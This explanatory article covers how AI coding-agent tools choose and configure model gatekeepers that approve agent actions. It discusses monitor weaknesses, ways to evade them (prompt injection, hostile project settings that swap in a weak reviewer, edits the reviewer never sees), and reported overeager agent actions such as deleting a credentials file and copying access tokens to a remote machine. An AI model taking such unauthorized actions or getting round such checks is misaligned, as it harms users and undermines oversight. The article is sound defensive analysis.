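# How agent tools set the minimum capability of their AI security gatekeepers

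## What a security gatekeeper does in an AI agent tool

An AI agent tool is a program that lets a language model act on a computer. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command or a change to a file, the program carries it out and returns the output, and the model proposes the next step. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way. Because some actions can destroy or leak data, the tools at first asked the user to approve them one by one, but people tire of that quickly. Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they get, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading.

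Many tools now put the question to a second language model instead. This model, the gatekeeper, decides whether a proposed action may run. Vendors also call it a classifier, reviewer, judge or approver. The main agent is the model that does the user's task and proposes the actions. Each check costs money and delays the work, which makes a small, cheap gatekeeper attractive. How capable must the gatekeeper be for the tool to rely on it?

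### One command, from proposal to verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in the version-control system Git, and it can exist on the user's machine, on a shared server, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete them there. The command for this is `git push origin --delete` followed by the branch names, a variant of the Git command that uploads work.

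An agent tool first checks each action against fixed rules, which are text patterns that a user or administrator has written in advance. No model is involved in this step. In Claude Code, rules that deny an action or require a person's answer take priority over the gatekeeper. As of early December 2026, most allow rules also approve an action without consulting the gatekeeper, and the tool does the same for read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. Listing branches is therefore approved without a check, but deleting them is not unless an allow rule matches the command. This can easily happen by accident, because a user who allows every command beginning with `git push`, to save clicks when uploading work, also allows the `git push` command that deletes remote branches.

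Codex mostly uses a sandbox to determine which actions go to review. The sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on what a command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands by default have no network access and can write only to the workspace, where Git's own folder stays read-only. Deleting a branch on a server needs the network, so the main agent has to ask for permission to leave the sandbox. If the user has turned on automatic review, that request goes to the gatekeeper. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the gatekeeper, which denied seven.

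A gatekeeper can protect only against the actions it checks, however capable its model is. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, stress-tested Claude Code and found that 36.8% of all state-changing actions were edits to project files, which the gatekeeper did not check. When the expected command-line program was missing, agents often achieved the same result by editing the underlying files.

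Suppose the deletion does reach the gatekeeper. In Claude Code, the gatekeeper receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the main agent's tool calls, but not the output of those calls. It therefore has the words "clean up old branches" and the delete command, but not the listing the agent worked from. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex gatekeeper receives a compact transcript that includes relevant tool outputs. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does.

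Anthropic's view is that this command should be blocked because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Codex decides by weighing an action's risk against the user's authorization. Its policy denies critical-risk actions outright, allows high-risk actions only if the user has sufficiently authorized them, and can allow lower-risk actions.

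When the gatekeeper blocks an action, the tool usually returns a reason to the main agent rather than involving a person straight away. The agent can then look for a safer route or ask the user which branches to remove. If the user still wants the deletion, Claude Code's gatekeeper accepts their approval only if it names both the action and what makes it dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex aborts the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Deep Agents Code, LangChain's coding agent, also returns to the ordinary approval prompt after repeated denials or failures, according to LangChain's *Approval modes*. If the gatekeeper times out or gives an answer that the program cannot read, Claude Code and Codex fail closed, which means the action does not run.

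### Overeager actions and prompt injection

The branch deletion is an overeager action, a step that serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorized. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an action as overeager if the prompt neither explicitly nor implicitly authorizes it and it either changes something on the system or reads from a fixed list of sensitive locations, such as the folder that holds a user's SSH keys. In the paper's leading example, the user asks for a folder of five files to be tidied. Three of the four agent products tested deleted an old file that held the only copy of the production credentials.

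*SNARE* (2026), which tests for such behavior, reports that about one task in five triggered it in 10,000 runs on harmless requests across 20 pairings of agent and model. The behavior can occur without bad intent, and *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) distinguishes it from scheming, where a model pursues goals that diverge from the user's. In one of the paper's examples, which comes from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive.

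In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, hoping that the agent will follow them. Anthropic regards every web page that an agent visits as a possible route of attack. A planted line in a project file could tell the agent to delete the same branches. The gatekeeper can stop the deletion without finding that line, because the user's request doesn't authorize the command, whatever prompted it. This is one reason Claude Code withholds tool outputs from its gatekeeper, which the planted text could also mislead. As a result, the gatekeeper cannot tell whether a name in the command came from a real listing or the agent made it up.

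Anthropic also lists as threats honest mistakes about what a command will affect and a model with goals of its own, but it tunes its gatekeeper to catch the mistakes and overeager actions.

### General models, guard models and probes

The gatekeepers in Claude Code, Codex and Deep Agents Code are general language models with a policy in their prompt. The policy is ordinary prose about what to block and what counts as permission, so anyone can revise it without retraining the model. Almost any model can be used this way, which makes the question of minimum capability most pressing for this kind of gatekeeper.

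A guard model is trained specifically to classify content or actions as safe or unsafe, and it is usually small. How well it works depends on which distinction it learned. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave several models 80 operations with valid permission and 80 without. Qwen3Guard, which sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content, allowed all of the permitted operations and 72 of the forbidden ones. GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI guard model that works from a written policy, got all 160 right, as did Qwen3.5-27B, a general model with a policy prompt.

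A probe scans incoming text before the main agent reads it. In Claude Code, it adds a warning when the text looks like an attempted injection. It is a gatekeeper only in a loose sense, because it doesn't decide whether actions are allowed. In the branch case, there is no hostile text for it to find.

### Why authorization is harder to judge than danger

Much of a command's danger is visible in the command itself, so even a simple filter can learn that mass deletion is risky. Authorization also depends on everything the user has said, so the same command may be authorized in one situation and unauthorized in another. Jing and colleagues built their test around this fact. A refund is allowed under an active delegation and forbidden once somebody has revoked it, so a model that has only learned to distrust refunds fails half the cases.

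Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, borrow a scheme from the US standards institute NIST, in which an authorization decision depends on who is acting, the action, its object and the environment. The request "Clean up old branches" settles only who is acting, leaving open whether to delete or archive, which branches count as old, and whether the shared server is included. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SudoBench*, point out that an agent also needs to know who gave an instruction and what that party may do. Even when the researchers labeled the source of each tool result and listed what the user was allowed to do, the agents they tested failed 37% of authorized requests.

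Anthropic's review of its own gatekeeper's errors is consistent with this. In most of the misses it examined, the gatekeeper correctly identified the force-push or deletion but treated an earlier remark, such as "clean up the PR", as consent to a step the remark did not mention.

A more capable gatekeeper model may not help much if the limits of the agent's permission were never stated. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 143 actions that exceeded the permitted scope in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. For 132 of them, neither the user's request nor any tool output contained the rule that the action broke. In one case, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted, but the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, which the request did not say. Stronger gatekeepers did not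 consistently miss fewer such actions. Adding the missing rules to the requests cut the share of those actions that the three products missed from 67–92% to 8–26%.

Capability may still matter, because the benchmark is more forgiving than real use. Its requests are deliberately vague, and the added rules come from the answer key. A gatekeeper can also treat silence as refusal. Under Anthropic's prompt, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. But this policy also blocks steps the user would have been happy with.

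Sometimes the user has clearly permitted an action, but nothing in the command indicates that it is dangerous. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the user told the agent to deploy a project by running a particular program. The agent did so, Claude Code's automatic mode allowed it, and the program overwrote a source file.

### Misses and false blocks

A gatekeeper can fail by allowing a dangerous action or by blocking a harmless one. The miss rate is the fraction of reviewed dangerous actions that it allows, and recall is one minus the miss rate. The false-block rate is the fraction of reviewed harmless actions that it blocks. The table uses invented counts for one gatekeeper that reviews 20 dangerous and 1,000 harmless actions at two settings.

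| | Normal setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Dangerous, blocked | 14 | 18 |
| Harmless, allowed | 990 | 900 |
| Harmless, blocked | 10 | 100 |
| **Miss rate** | 6/20 = 30% | 2/20 = 10% |
| **False-block rate** | 10/1,000 = 1% | 100/1,000 = 10% |

The stricter setting moves doubtful cases from "allow" to "block", and because most actions are harmless, most of the doubtful ones are too. Here it stops four more dangerous actions and 90 more harmless ones. Jing and colleagues found a worse ratio when they put GPT-OSS Safeguard behind Qwen3.5-27B as a second reviewer and required both to agree. This prevented one wrong approval but blocked 171 more lawful requests. False blocks can also weaken security, because a user who meets too many of them may switch the gatekeeper off.

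Claude Code uses a cascade of two checks. The first is quick and has instructions to err toward blocking. Any action it flags then gets a slower review with written reasoning. Anthropic found that this review removes most of the false blocks but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

A low miss rate on its own is poor evidence that a weak model can do the gatekeeper's job. A gatekeeper that fails closed blocks an operation whenever it cannot produce a readable answer, so one that never produces a readable answer misses nothing. Jing and colleagues found this problem with the small model Qwen3.5-9B. When they asked for a structured report, it let through none of the forbidden operations and only 10 of the 80 lawful ones. When they forced its output into a valid format, it still let through no forbidden operations, but it allowed 71 of the lawful ones.

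### What a floor can mean

The capability floor can mean the weakest model that a tool accepts as gatekeeper or the weakest model that the tool's evidence supports using in that role, and these may be different models.

Some capability minimums are product rules that exclude weaker models. Claude Code does not offer automatic review in sessions that run certain older models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Strictly, this rule applies to the main agent, but it also affects the gatekeeper because the session's own model usually does the reviewing when the default gatekeeper is unavailable.

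A test can also set the minimum capability. Several candidate models judge the same labeled actions, and the tester picks the weakest one whose miss and false-block rates are both tolerable. OpenAI has published part of such an argument. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better in their evaluations at detecting risk and working out what the user intended. That is a reason to prefer a strong gatekeeper, but it doesn't show how weak a model can be and still be good enough.

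Deep Agents Code sets a minimum only through its default gatekeeper model, which users can change. The default depends on the main agent's provider, and LangChain says it chose these defaults for lower latency. If a provider has no listed default, the main agent's own model reviews the actions it has just proposed, regardless of how capable that model is.

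## Tools whose vendor selects the gatekeeper: Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex each come with a gatekeeper model chosen by the vendor. Claude Code users can change the gatekeeper, sometimes without meaning to, because in some sessions the model that does the work also reviews it.

Claude Code's automatic review, which Anthropic calls auto mode, follows two rules. An eligibility rule lists the main-agent models that may run in auto mode, and a selection rule determines which model reviews their actions. Anthropic has changed both rules since launching auto mode in March 2026.

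The models belong to four families. The Claude Code changelog by Anthropic (2026) lists input prices for the newest model in each family, at $0.10 per million tokens for Haiku 5.5, $2 for Sonnet 5.5, $4 for Opus 5.5 and $8 for Fable 5.2. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

### Which main agents may use auto mode

Auto mode began as a research preview. According to claude-almanac's *Auto Mode*, a third-party summary of the documentation, the main agent had to be Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, and Haiku and Claude 3 models did not qualify. Anthropic then widened access. On April 16, subscribers to its Max plan could use auto mode with Opus 4.7, according to the changelog (Anthropic, 2026). In early June, Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) announced auto mode for Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI (also called Agent Platform) and Microsoft Foundry, three cloud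 platforms that offer Claude models.

The table combines the launch rules with those in Anthropic's guide *Choose a permission mode* as it stood on September 23 and two months later.

| Date in 2026 | Main agents allowed | Main agents excluded | Default gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Haiku, Claude 3 | Sonnet 4.6 |
| September 23 | Anthropic's own API: Sonnet 4.6 or later, Opus 4.6 or later, Fable. Three cloud platforms: Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 or later, Fable | All Haiku models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Claude 3 | Sonnet 5 |
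| November 24 | Three cloud platforms: Sonnet 5 or later, Opus 4.7 or later, Haiku 5.5, Fable | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Claude 3 | Sonnet 5 |

Haiku 5.5 came out on October 7, and Anthropic allowed it but no older Haiku. The cut-off depends more on a model's generation than on its price, since the cheapest current model qualifies and Opus 4.5, from a much more expensive family, does not.

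If the main agent does not qualify for auto mode, the session starts in Manual mode, in which a person approves most actions. At launch, users had to look for auto mode. Anthropic made it the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, and extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan and provider on September 28. For users who have never changed the setting, the eligibility rule now largely determines whether a person or a model reviews the agent's actions.

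Anthropic gives no reason for the cut-off, but it may relate to how the main agent behaves when the gatekeeper blocks it. Anthropic says each block comes with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the boundary. A main agent that follows this instruction badly would waste the user's time or try the blocked action in another form. The cut-off also limits which models can end up as gatekeeper, whether or not Anthropic intended it.

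### Which model reviews

In the launch design, Anthropic used Sonnet 4.6 for both the quick check and the slower review, and kept the quick check short by limiting its answer to a single token, yes or no. The review used the same prompt with a different final instruction.

By September 23 Sonnet 5 had become the default reviewer, and it still was two months later. Anthropic updated the main agent's models faster. It released Opus 5.5 on September 22 and that day made Opus the default on the two plans that had still started with Sonnet. Sonnet 5.5 followed within a week and Fable 5.2 in November. Where Claude Code makes its own review requests, a subscriber who keeps the defaults has Opus 5.5 proposing actions and the older, cheaper Sonnet 5 reviewing them.

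Anthropic does not automatically make each new model the gatekeeper. Organizations can use the variable `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_SONNET_MODEL` to choose which model "Sonnet" refers to, and this can also change the gatekeeper. On October 2, Anthropic added an exception for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. If the variable is set to either model, Claude Code ignores it when choosing the gatekeeper and uses Sonnet 5. Anthropic gave no reason in the changelog. A gatekeeper's long policy prompt may well need testing and adjusting for each new model, in which case a more capable model is not automatically a safe replacement.

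### When the main agent's model takes over

According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses the session's own model as the gatekeeper if the provider doesn't offer the default, Sonnet 5, or the organization's model policy excludes it. A session on Fable gets an Opus model instead.

Under the September rules, a session whose main agent was Sonnet 4.6 also had Sonnet 4.6 as gatekeeper, even if Sonnet 5 was available. In other sessions, the first review request tested whether Sonnet 5 could be reached. For the rest of the session, the gatekeeper was Sonnet 5 if the request succeeded, or the fallback if Sonnet 5 was unavailable.

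Something similar probably happened as early as April. On the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic fixed a fault in which auto mode reported that model as "temporarily unavailable". This message names the model that was supposed to review the session, so Opus 4.7 was apparently reviewing its own sessions.

The eligibility rule matters for the gatekeeper because of this fallback. Under the September rules, the fallback had to be a model allowed as main agent, or Opus in a Fable session. No gatekeeper chosen this way could therefore be older than the 4.6 generation, which included the original gatekeeper. Anthropic may have wanted this, although it doesn't explain why the cloud platforms excluded Sonnet 4.6 as a main agent.

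Haiku 5.5 can now serve as a gatekeeper. Suppose a company's policy allows Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 but not Sonnet 5, and a developer picks Haiku to save money. Under the general fallback rule, Haiku 5.5 then reviews the actions that Haiku 5.5 proposes. Its input price is a twentieth of Sonnet 5.5's. Whether admitting Haiku 5.5 lowered the capability floor depends on how well it judges authorization compared with Sonnet 4.6, since a cheap new model can outperform an expensive old one. But the developer chose Haiku to write code, and the company may not have considered gatekeepers when it wrote the policy.

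### Review on the server

Claude Code can send its own review requests, in which the program on the user's machine assembles a shortened transcript and passes it to the gatekeeper. In September 2026, Anthropic began moving this work to the server. When the main agent sends an ordinary model request, the server now also checks the actions the agent proposes and returns the verdicts with the response.

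On September 15, Anthropic switched Bedrock, Vertex AI and Foundry from server review back to checks made through Claude Code's own requests "for now". Four days later, it made server review the default there. On September 23, it extended server review to read-only and sandboxed shell commands, which had previously run without waiting for a verdict.

Anthropic names Sonnet 5 as the default model for review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In a session with server review, Claude Code sends these requests only for calls the server doesn't review. Typing `/status` shows whether server review is on, but that row of the output doesn't show which model is judging the user's commands.

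If the server doesn't review a session at all, for example because a company's proxy drops the request for review or strips out the results, Claude Code usually goes back to its own requests. Since November 6, however, sessions with telemetry or feature flags turned off no longer do this, even behind such a proxy. Instead, Claude Code asks the user about any call the server can't check, or denies it. This change doesn't apply to Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry.

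### Choosing the gatekeeper by hand

On October 16, in version 2.1.302, Anthropic added a setting called `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_MODEL`, which sets the gatekeeper directly. It takes a full model identifier, including those that cloud providers use. Anthropic's example selects Sonnet 4.6, which was the gatekeeper at launch.

The setting that names the gatekeeper model has no effect on server review, which is now the default in most sessions. To choose a particular gatekeeper, a user must also turn off server review with `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER=0`. On some accounts, the user then pays for the reviews.

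Claude Code can ignore the chosen model in other situations too. When it does, it writes the reason to its debug log, along with any step the user can take. Anthropic suggests that users check which model is reviewing by starting a session with `--debug-file`, having the agent run `curl https://example.com`, and searching the log for `classifier_request_started`, the line that includes the model's name. The `curl` command needs a review because it accesses the network, unless a permission rule already covers it.

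If the setting names a model that the provider doesn't serve, the review request can fail on every attempt. Claude Code then blocks the action each time until the user corrects or removes the setting. This is inconvenient but safer than silently switching to another model.

### The reviewer in Codex

In April 2026, OpenAI ran the Codex gatekeeper on GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the effort setting limits how many. OpenAI updated Auto-review over the summer, so the April configuration may no longer apply.

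The choice fits OpenAI's finding that more powerful models made better reviewers. It also shows that the model and the amount of reasoning are separate decisions. OpenAI had a strong model reason briefly about every action it reviewed, which is practical in Codex because the sandbox settles most cases first. Anthropic had Sonnet 4.6 give a one-token answer and let it reason only about the actions it had flagged. A claim that a model is good enough for the job is therefore incomplete without the amount of reasoning allowed, because the same model may pass at one setting and fail at another.

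### How the inputs change the task

The two gatekeepers receive different evidence, so they need different abilities. Claude Code's review requests omit the main agent's explanations and the results of its commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the gatekeeper to make a bad decision, for example by claiming to own what it is trying to delete.

Anthropic's tests of other inputs show that more information is not always better, even for a fairly capable model. When the company added the main agent's messages and the tool results, the gatekeeper did worse on a set of real overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and exposes the gatekeeper to less of the agent's framing. When the company sent only the tool calls, the gatekeeper missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

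These inputs spare the gatekeeper most of the work of resisting persuasion and hidden instructions, but it still has to understand code. Anthropic prompts it to judge what an action would do, however the command looks. If the agent writes and runs a script that assembles a shell command, the gatekeeper has to work out what that command is. A model that recognizes `rm -rf` but can't follow a short Python program would miss the command.

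Capability cannot make up for information that the gatekeeper never receives. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that it might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it knew too little about the user's environment. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps by other means:

- The command `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes whatever folder the variable `VAR` names. If nothing in the gatekeeper's transcript assigns that variable, a default rule blocks the command until the user names the path or the agent writes it out in full.
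- Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself runs `git status` and tells the gatekeeper whether there is any such work to lose.
- Organizations can describe their trusted repositories, domains and storage in ordinary prose. Anthropic does not let the gatekeeper read these descriptions from a project's own settings files, because anyone who can change the project could then add exceptions for themselves.

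The policy that the gatekeeper has to apply has grown. At launch it had more than twenty rules for blocking. By late November Anthropic's documentation listed about 45 kinds of action that auto mode blocks by default, many with exceptions. Nothing overrides a "hard" rule, but a "soft" rule gives way to a listed exception or to a user's message that specifically describes the action. The gatekeeper therefore has to keep track of exceptions and precedence as well as recognize dangerous commands. Each added rule also makes earlier tests of the gatekeeper a little less informative.

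Long sessions also require a gatekeeper that can read a lot of text at once. If the user says "don't push", Claude Code does not store this as a rule, so the gatekeeper has to find it in the transcript at every check. The instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. The transcript can also become too long for the gatekeeper to read at once. A small model that can read only a little text at a time could not review such a session, even if its judgment is good.

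Delegation can hide the limits of the user's permission. A main agent may hand part of a task to a subagent, which is another run of a model with its own instructions. In that run, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so any action it calls for looks authorized. Claude Code therefore has the gatekeeper check the assignment before the subagent starts, while the user's actual request is still available. The gatekeeper then reviews the subagent's actions as usual and examines its work at the end, when it can only attach a warning to the report.

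In September, Anthropic stated that the gatekeeper does not receive tool results. By November, Anthropic had limited this statement to requests that Claude Code itself sends. Users therefore cannot assume that server review works from the same restricted transcript.

The Codex gatekeeper receives tool outputs, so it has more information than Claude Code's. In the branch-deletion case, it could check the agent's listing to see whether the names in the command were real, and it could inspect the repository. But tool outputs may also contain an attacker's text, which the gatekeeper has to use as evidence without following any instructions in it. It also has to recognize when a check is worth running. A weak model might do tolerably well with Claude Code's short transcript and badly with Codex's longer one, or it might do better in Codex because the transcript includes the crucial fact. Results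 from one tool therefore do not establish the minimum capability for the other.

### When the gatekeeper gives no verdict

Both tools fail closed, meaning they block an action when the gatekeeper returns no verdict, but how long the block lasts depends on why the verdict is missing. In Claude Code, retrying usually works if the gatekeeper is overloaded or its answer is unreadable. On Bedrock, the failure can repeat indefinitely if the customer's account lacks permission to use the gatekeeper model. The main agent still works, but every action that needs a review stays blocked.

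Sometimes a separate safety filter on Anthropic's API refuses the review request because of something earlier in the conversation. Retrying does not help, since the same text triggers the filter again. Claude Code tells the main agent that the refusal is not a judgment on the action, and does not count it toward the limit on repeated blocks. The user can start a new conversation, or switch to another permission mode and approve the action personally. If the conversation is too long for the gatekeeper, Claude Code may try to condense it or ask the user to decide.

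With server review, a missing verdict also blocks the action, and Claude Code ends the turn after ten responses in a row without one. Users can install small programs, called hooks, that modify an action before it runs. If a hook changes an action after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can also deny the changed action, because nothing has reviewed the new version.

Organizations can connect Codex to a provider other than OpenAI, which may not offer OpenAI's reviewer model. If Codex treated the missing model like any other failed review, it would deny every request to leave the sandbox. If it used the main agent's model instead, work would continue, but nobody would have chosen that model as a gatekeeper. An organization with such a setup should find out which happens before it relies on automatic review, for example by first having the agent run a harmless command that needs network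 access. Denials on every attempt would suggest that the reviewer is missing, but an approval would not show which model gave it.

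## Tools that let users choose the gatekeeper

Anthropic and OpenAI can choose a gatekeeper for their users because they also make the models. Many other agent tools work with models from several companies, and their developers can't assume that every user has access to the same one. These tools let the user choose the gatekeeper, and most use a default if the user doesn't choose one. LangChain documents this process in particular detail for Deep Agents Code. Product details below are as of early December 2026.

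### The defaults in Deep Agents Code

Deep Agents Code asks a person to approve consequential actions unless the user turns on its Auto mode. In Auto mode, fixed rules let routine actions through, such as an edit to an ordinary source file or the command `git status`. The gatekeeper reviews the rest, including `git commit` and edits to files that control automated builds. If the main agent proposes several such actions at once, the gatekeeper judges them as a batch.

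The default gatekeeper depends on which company provides the main agent's model:

| Main agent's provider | Default gatekeeper |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Any other | The main agent's own model |

LangChain gives lower latency as its only reason for the three named defaults. It says users can pick a different model to control cost and latency, but doesn't mention accuracy.

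The three models may well differ in capability. Sonnet 5 is also Claude Code's default gatekeeper, while Luna seems to be a lighter model. LangChain labels GPT-6 Luna "fast" and GPT-6.1 Sol "powerful" in an example of how to send easy and hard tasks to different models. GPT-6 Luna is newer than the default gatekeeper, GPT-5.6 Luna. A user who switches the main agent from a Claude model to a GPT model also gets a different gatekeeper, and LangChain's documentation doesn't compare the two gatekeepers.

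LangChain has changed which model acts as gatekeeper when the user doesn't choose one. According to LangChain's *AUTO_CLASSIFIER_MODEL*, the main agent's model used to do the reviewing. LangChain's *config file* now sets default gatekeepers for some providers, while the old rule still applies to the rest. The change made the gatekeeper weaker for some users and stronger for others. For example, people who work with Opus 5.5 or Haiku 4.5 used to have that same model as gatekeeper, and both groups now have Sonnet 5. Where there is a provider default, it therefore works as a kind of minimum for users who leave the setting alone, although LangChain chose it for speed.

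Six sources can determine the gatekeeper. Deep Agents Code uses the first one in this order that has a value:

1. the `/auto model` command, for the current session
2. the `--auto-classifier-model` flag, when the user starts the program
3. the environment variable `DEEPAGENTS_CODE_AUTO_CLASSIFIER_MODEL`
4. the `auto_classifier` entry in the user's configuration file
5. the provider default
6. the main agent's model

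The command `/auto model clear` selects the main agent's model as the gatekeeper, skipping the provider default that applies when the setting is left unset. The program sends an explicit marker for this choice. According to LangChain, a blank value would leave the earlier gatekeeper approving actions after the screen showed that it had been removed.

Deep Agents Code displays the name of the reviewing model when Auto mode turns on, whereas a Claude Code user who overrides the gatekeeper has to check a debug log to confirm the override.

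### Protecting the choice of model

LangChain treats the gatekeeper setting as a security control and protects it in two ways.

If Deep Agents Code cannot load the gatekeeper because the user mistyped its name, has no credentials for it or hasn't installed its provider's software, it denies the actions that need review, and after repeated failures it asks the user. The error message names the broken setting, so that the user fixes it instead of waiting for an outage to end. The main agent's model can be the gatekeeper when the user or the default rule selects it, but Deep Agents Code never substitutes it for a model that the user configured. Claude Code is less strict, since the session's own model can take over when Sonnet 5 is unavailable.

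The other protection concerns projects copied from somebody else. Such a project can contain an `.env` file, which sets environment variables for programs that run there. An attacker could try to publish a project with a hidden instruction for the main agent and an `.env` file that selects a gatekeeper too weak to stop it. To prevent this, Deep Agents Code ignores the gatekeeper setting in a project's `.env` and accepts it only from places the user controls, such as the shell or a file in the user's home folder. Projects also can't set the time limit on reviews, according to LangChain's *AUTO_CLASSIFIER_TIMEOUT*, so a hostile project can't make every review time out. The same ban covers variables that could make the computer run the wrong program, such as `PATH` and `GIT_SSH_COMMAND`.

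Even if an attacker can't change which model acts as the gatekeeper, they may be able to change its instructions. Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, lets users add plain-language hints about what to allow. According to *Auto Mode*, the documentation for version 0.17.0, the program merges hints from the system, user and workspace settings and inserts them into the gatekeeper's prompt. Workspace settings are part of the project, so a copied project could include a hint that describes uploads to an attacker's server as routine. The documentation mentions no exception for this case. Anthropic keeps project settings out of the comparable part of Claude Code's prompt. A strong gatekeeper might recognize a malicious hint, but it is meant to apply the policy it receives.

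### What Deep Agents Code does not check

LangChain's protections ensure that the model the user picked does the review, but they don't test whether it can tell an authorized action from an unauthorized one.

When a user saves a default gatekeeper, the program refuses only models whose provider software is missing. LangChain's *AUTO_CLASSIFIER_DEFAULT_SCOPE* calls the saving step "validation-free". The program never gives the model a sample command to judge. Elsewhere, LangChain's configuration guide uses `ollama:qwen3:4b`, a four-billion-parameter model that runs on an ordinary computer, as an example model. The documented rules would let a user choose it as gatekeeper.

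A gatekeeper does have to return its verdicts in the expected format and on time. The default limit is 20 seconds per batch, and users can set it anywhere from one second to five minutes. Deep Agents Code denies a batch that misses the deadline. If this keeps happening, LangChain recommends trying a faster model first and raising the limit only if that doesn't help. Suppose a strong reasoning model needs 25 seconds for a long batch. A user who follows this advice switches to a faster model and the denials stop, but the user doesn't find out how many more dangerous actions the new model lets through.

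An organization might want to set its own minimum. Deep Agents Code has an optional list of allowed models, `[models].allowed`, which hides all others from the model switcher and rejects them "if selected elsewhere". The list may also apply to the gatekeeper, but LangChain doesn't specify. An administrator can find out by trying to select an unlisted model with `/auto model`.

The choice of model also matters less for actions that the gatekeeper doesn't review. Auto mode reviews the main agent's decision to hand work to a subagent but not the subagent's own actions, which Claude Code does check. Auto mode also relies on external tools' own read-only labels, so a better gatekeeper won't help if a label is false. LangChain says it made this compromise deliberately for the beta version.

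### Tools that reuse the main agent's model

Nous Research changed its default in the opposite direction from LangChain, which had moved away from the main agent's model to save time. Nous Research's open-source Hermes Agent uses "auxiliary" models for side jobs such as summarizing web pages, naming conversations and approving dangerous commands. In earlier versions, users who reached their models through an aggregator, a service that sells access to many companies' models, got a cheap default model for these jobs. The main agent's model now does them by default because, according to Nous Research's *Configuration*, paying users were surprised to find a different model handling part of their work. Neither company explains its change by how well the models judge commands.

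Nous Research warns that running side jobs on an expensive reasoning model adds meaningful cost. It advises users who want these jobs to be cheap and fast to choose a model for each one, such as Gemini Flash for images and web pages. The approval job is in the same menu, but Nous Research gives no specific advice for it. A user who picks the cheapest model for every job in the menu will also replace the gatekeeper with that model.

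The gatekeeper in Hermes Agent has a narrower job than the one in Deep Agents Code. Nous Research's *Security* explains that the program first compares each shell command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as recursive deletion. Only commands that match go to the gatekeeper, which approves the low-risk ones, denies the dangerous ones and passes uncertain cases to the user. A weak gatekeeper can therefore do harm only with commands that match the list, and the user can still decide the uncertain cases if the model recognizes them as uncertain. A fixed blocklist also stops catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole file system, and neither the gatekeeper nor the user can override it. But a dangerous command that matches no pattern runs without any review.

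If the chosen gatekeeper is unreachable, Hermes Agent can try a list of substitutes set up by the user and, finally, the main agent's model. Nous Research calls this last step a safety net, while LangChain rules it out as unsafe for a security control. Which approach is riskier depends on the models. A strong main agent's model may judge better than the gatekeeper it replaces, but the user doesn't choose it for that purpose.

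Hermes Agent also comes closest to offering a numerical minimum. Users of the aggregator OpenRouter can send any side job to a router that picks a model automatically, and can set a minimum coding score between 0 and 1. Nous Research's example applies this to summarizing long conversations, but the approval job accepts the same kind of setting. Such a score could exclude models that can't follow a script, but it wouldn't measure whether a model understands what the user has authorized.

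The open-source agent goose doesn't let the user choose a separate model for the gatekeeper. goose's *Adversary Mode* describes a reviewer that always uses the same model and provider as the main agent and compares each tool call with the user's original task, recent messages and a file of rules. The user turns the reviewer on by creating the rules file and needs no extra account, but anyone who picks a small model for the main agent gets an equally small gatekeeper. If the reviewer fails for any reason, goose lets the call run. The launch post, goose's *adversary mode* (2026), discloses this and includes sample rules against stealing data and installing malware.

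Qwen Code reviews actions with the user's configured "fast model", or with the main agent's model if the user hasn't configured one. Users may well have picked their fast model for quick chores before they turned on automatic review. Like Claude Code, Qwen Code uses a cascade, with a first check that takes about 300 milliseconds and a slower review that can bring the total to three to five seconds. The documentation lists a transcript too long for the fast model as one cause of failed reviews. When a review fails, Qwen Code blocks the action, and after two failures in a row it asks the user about the next action.

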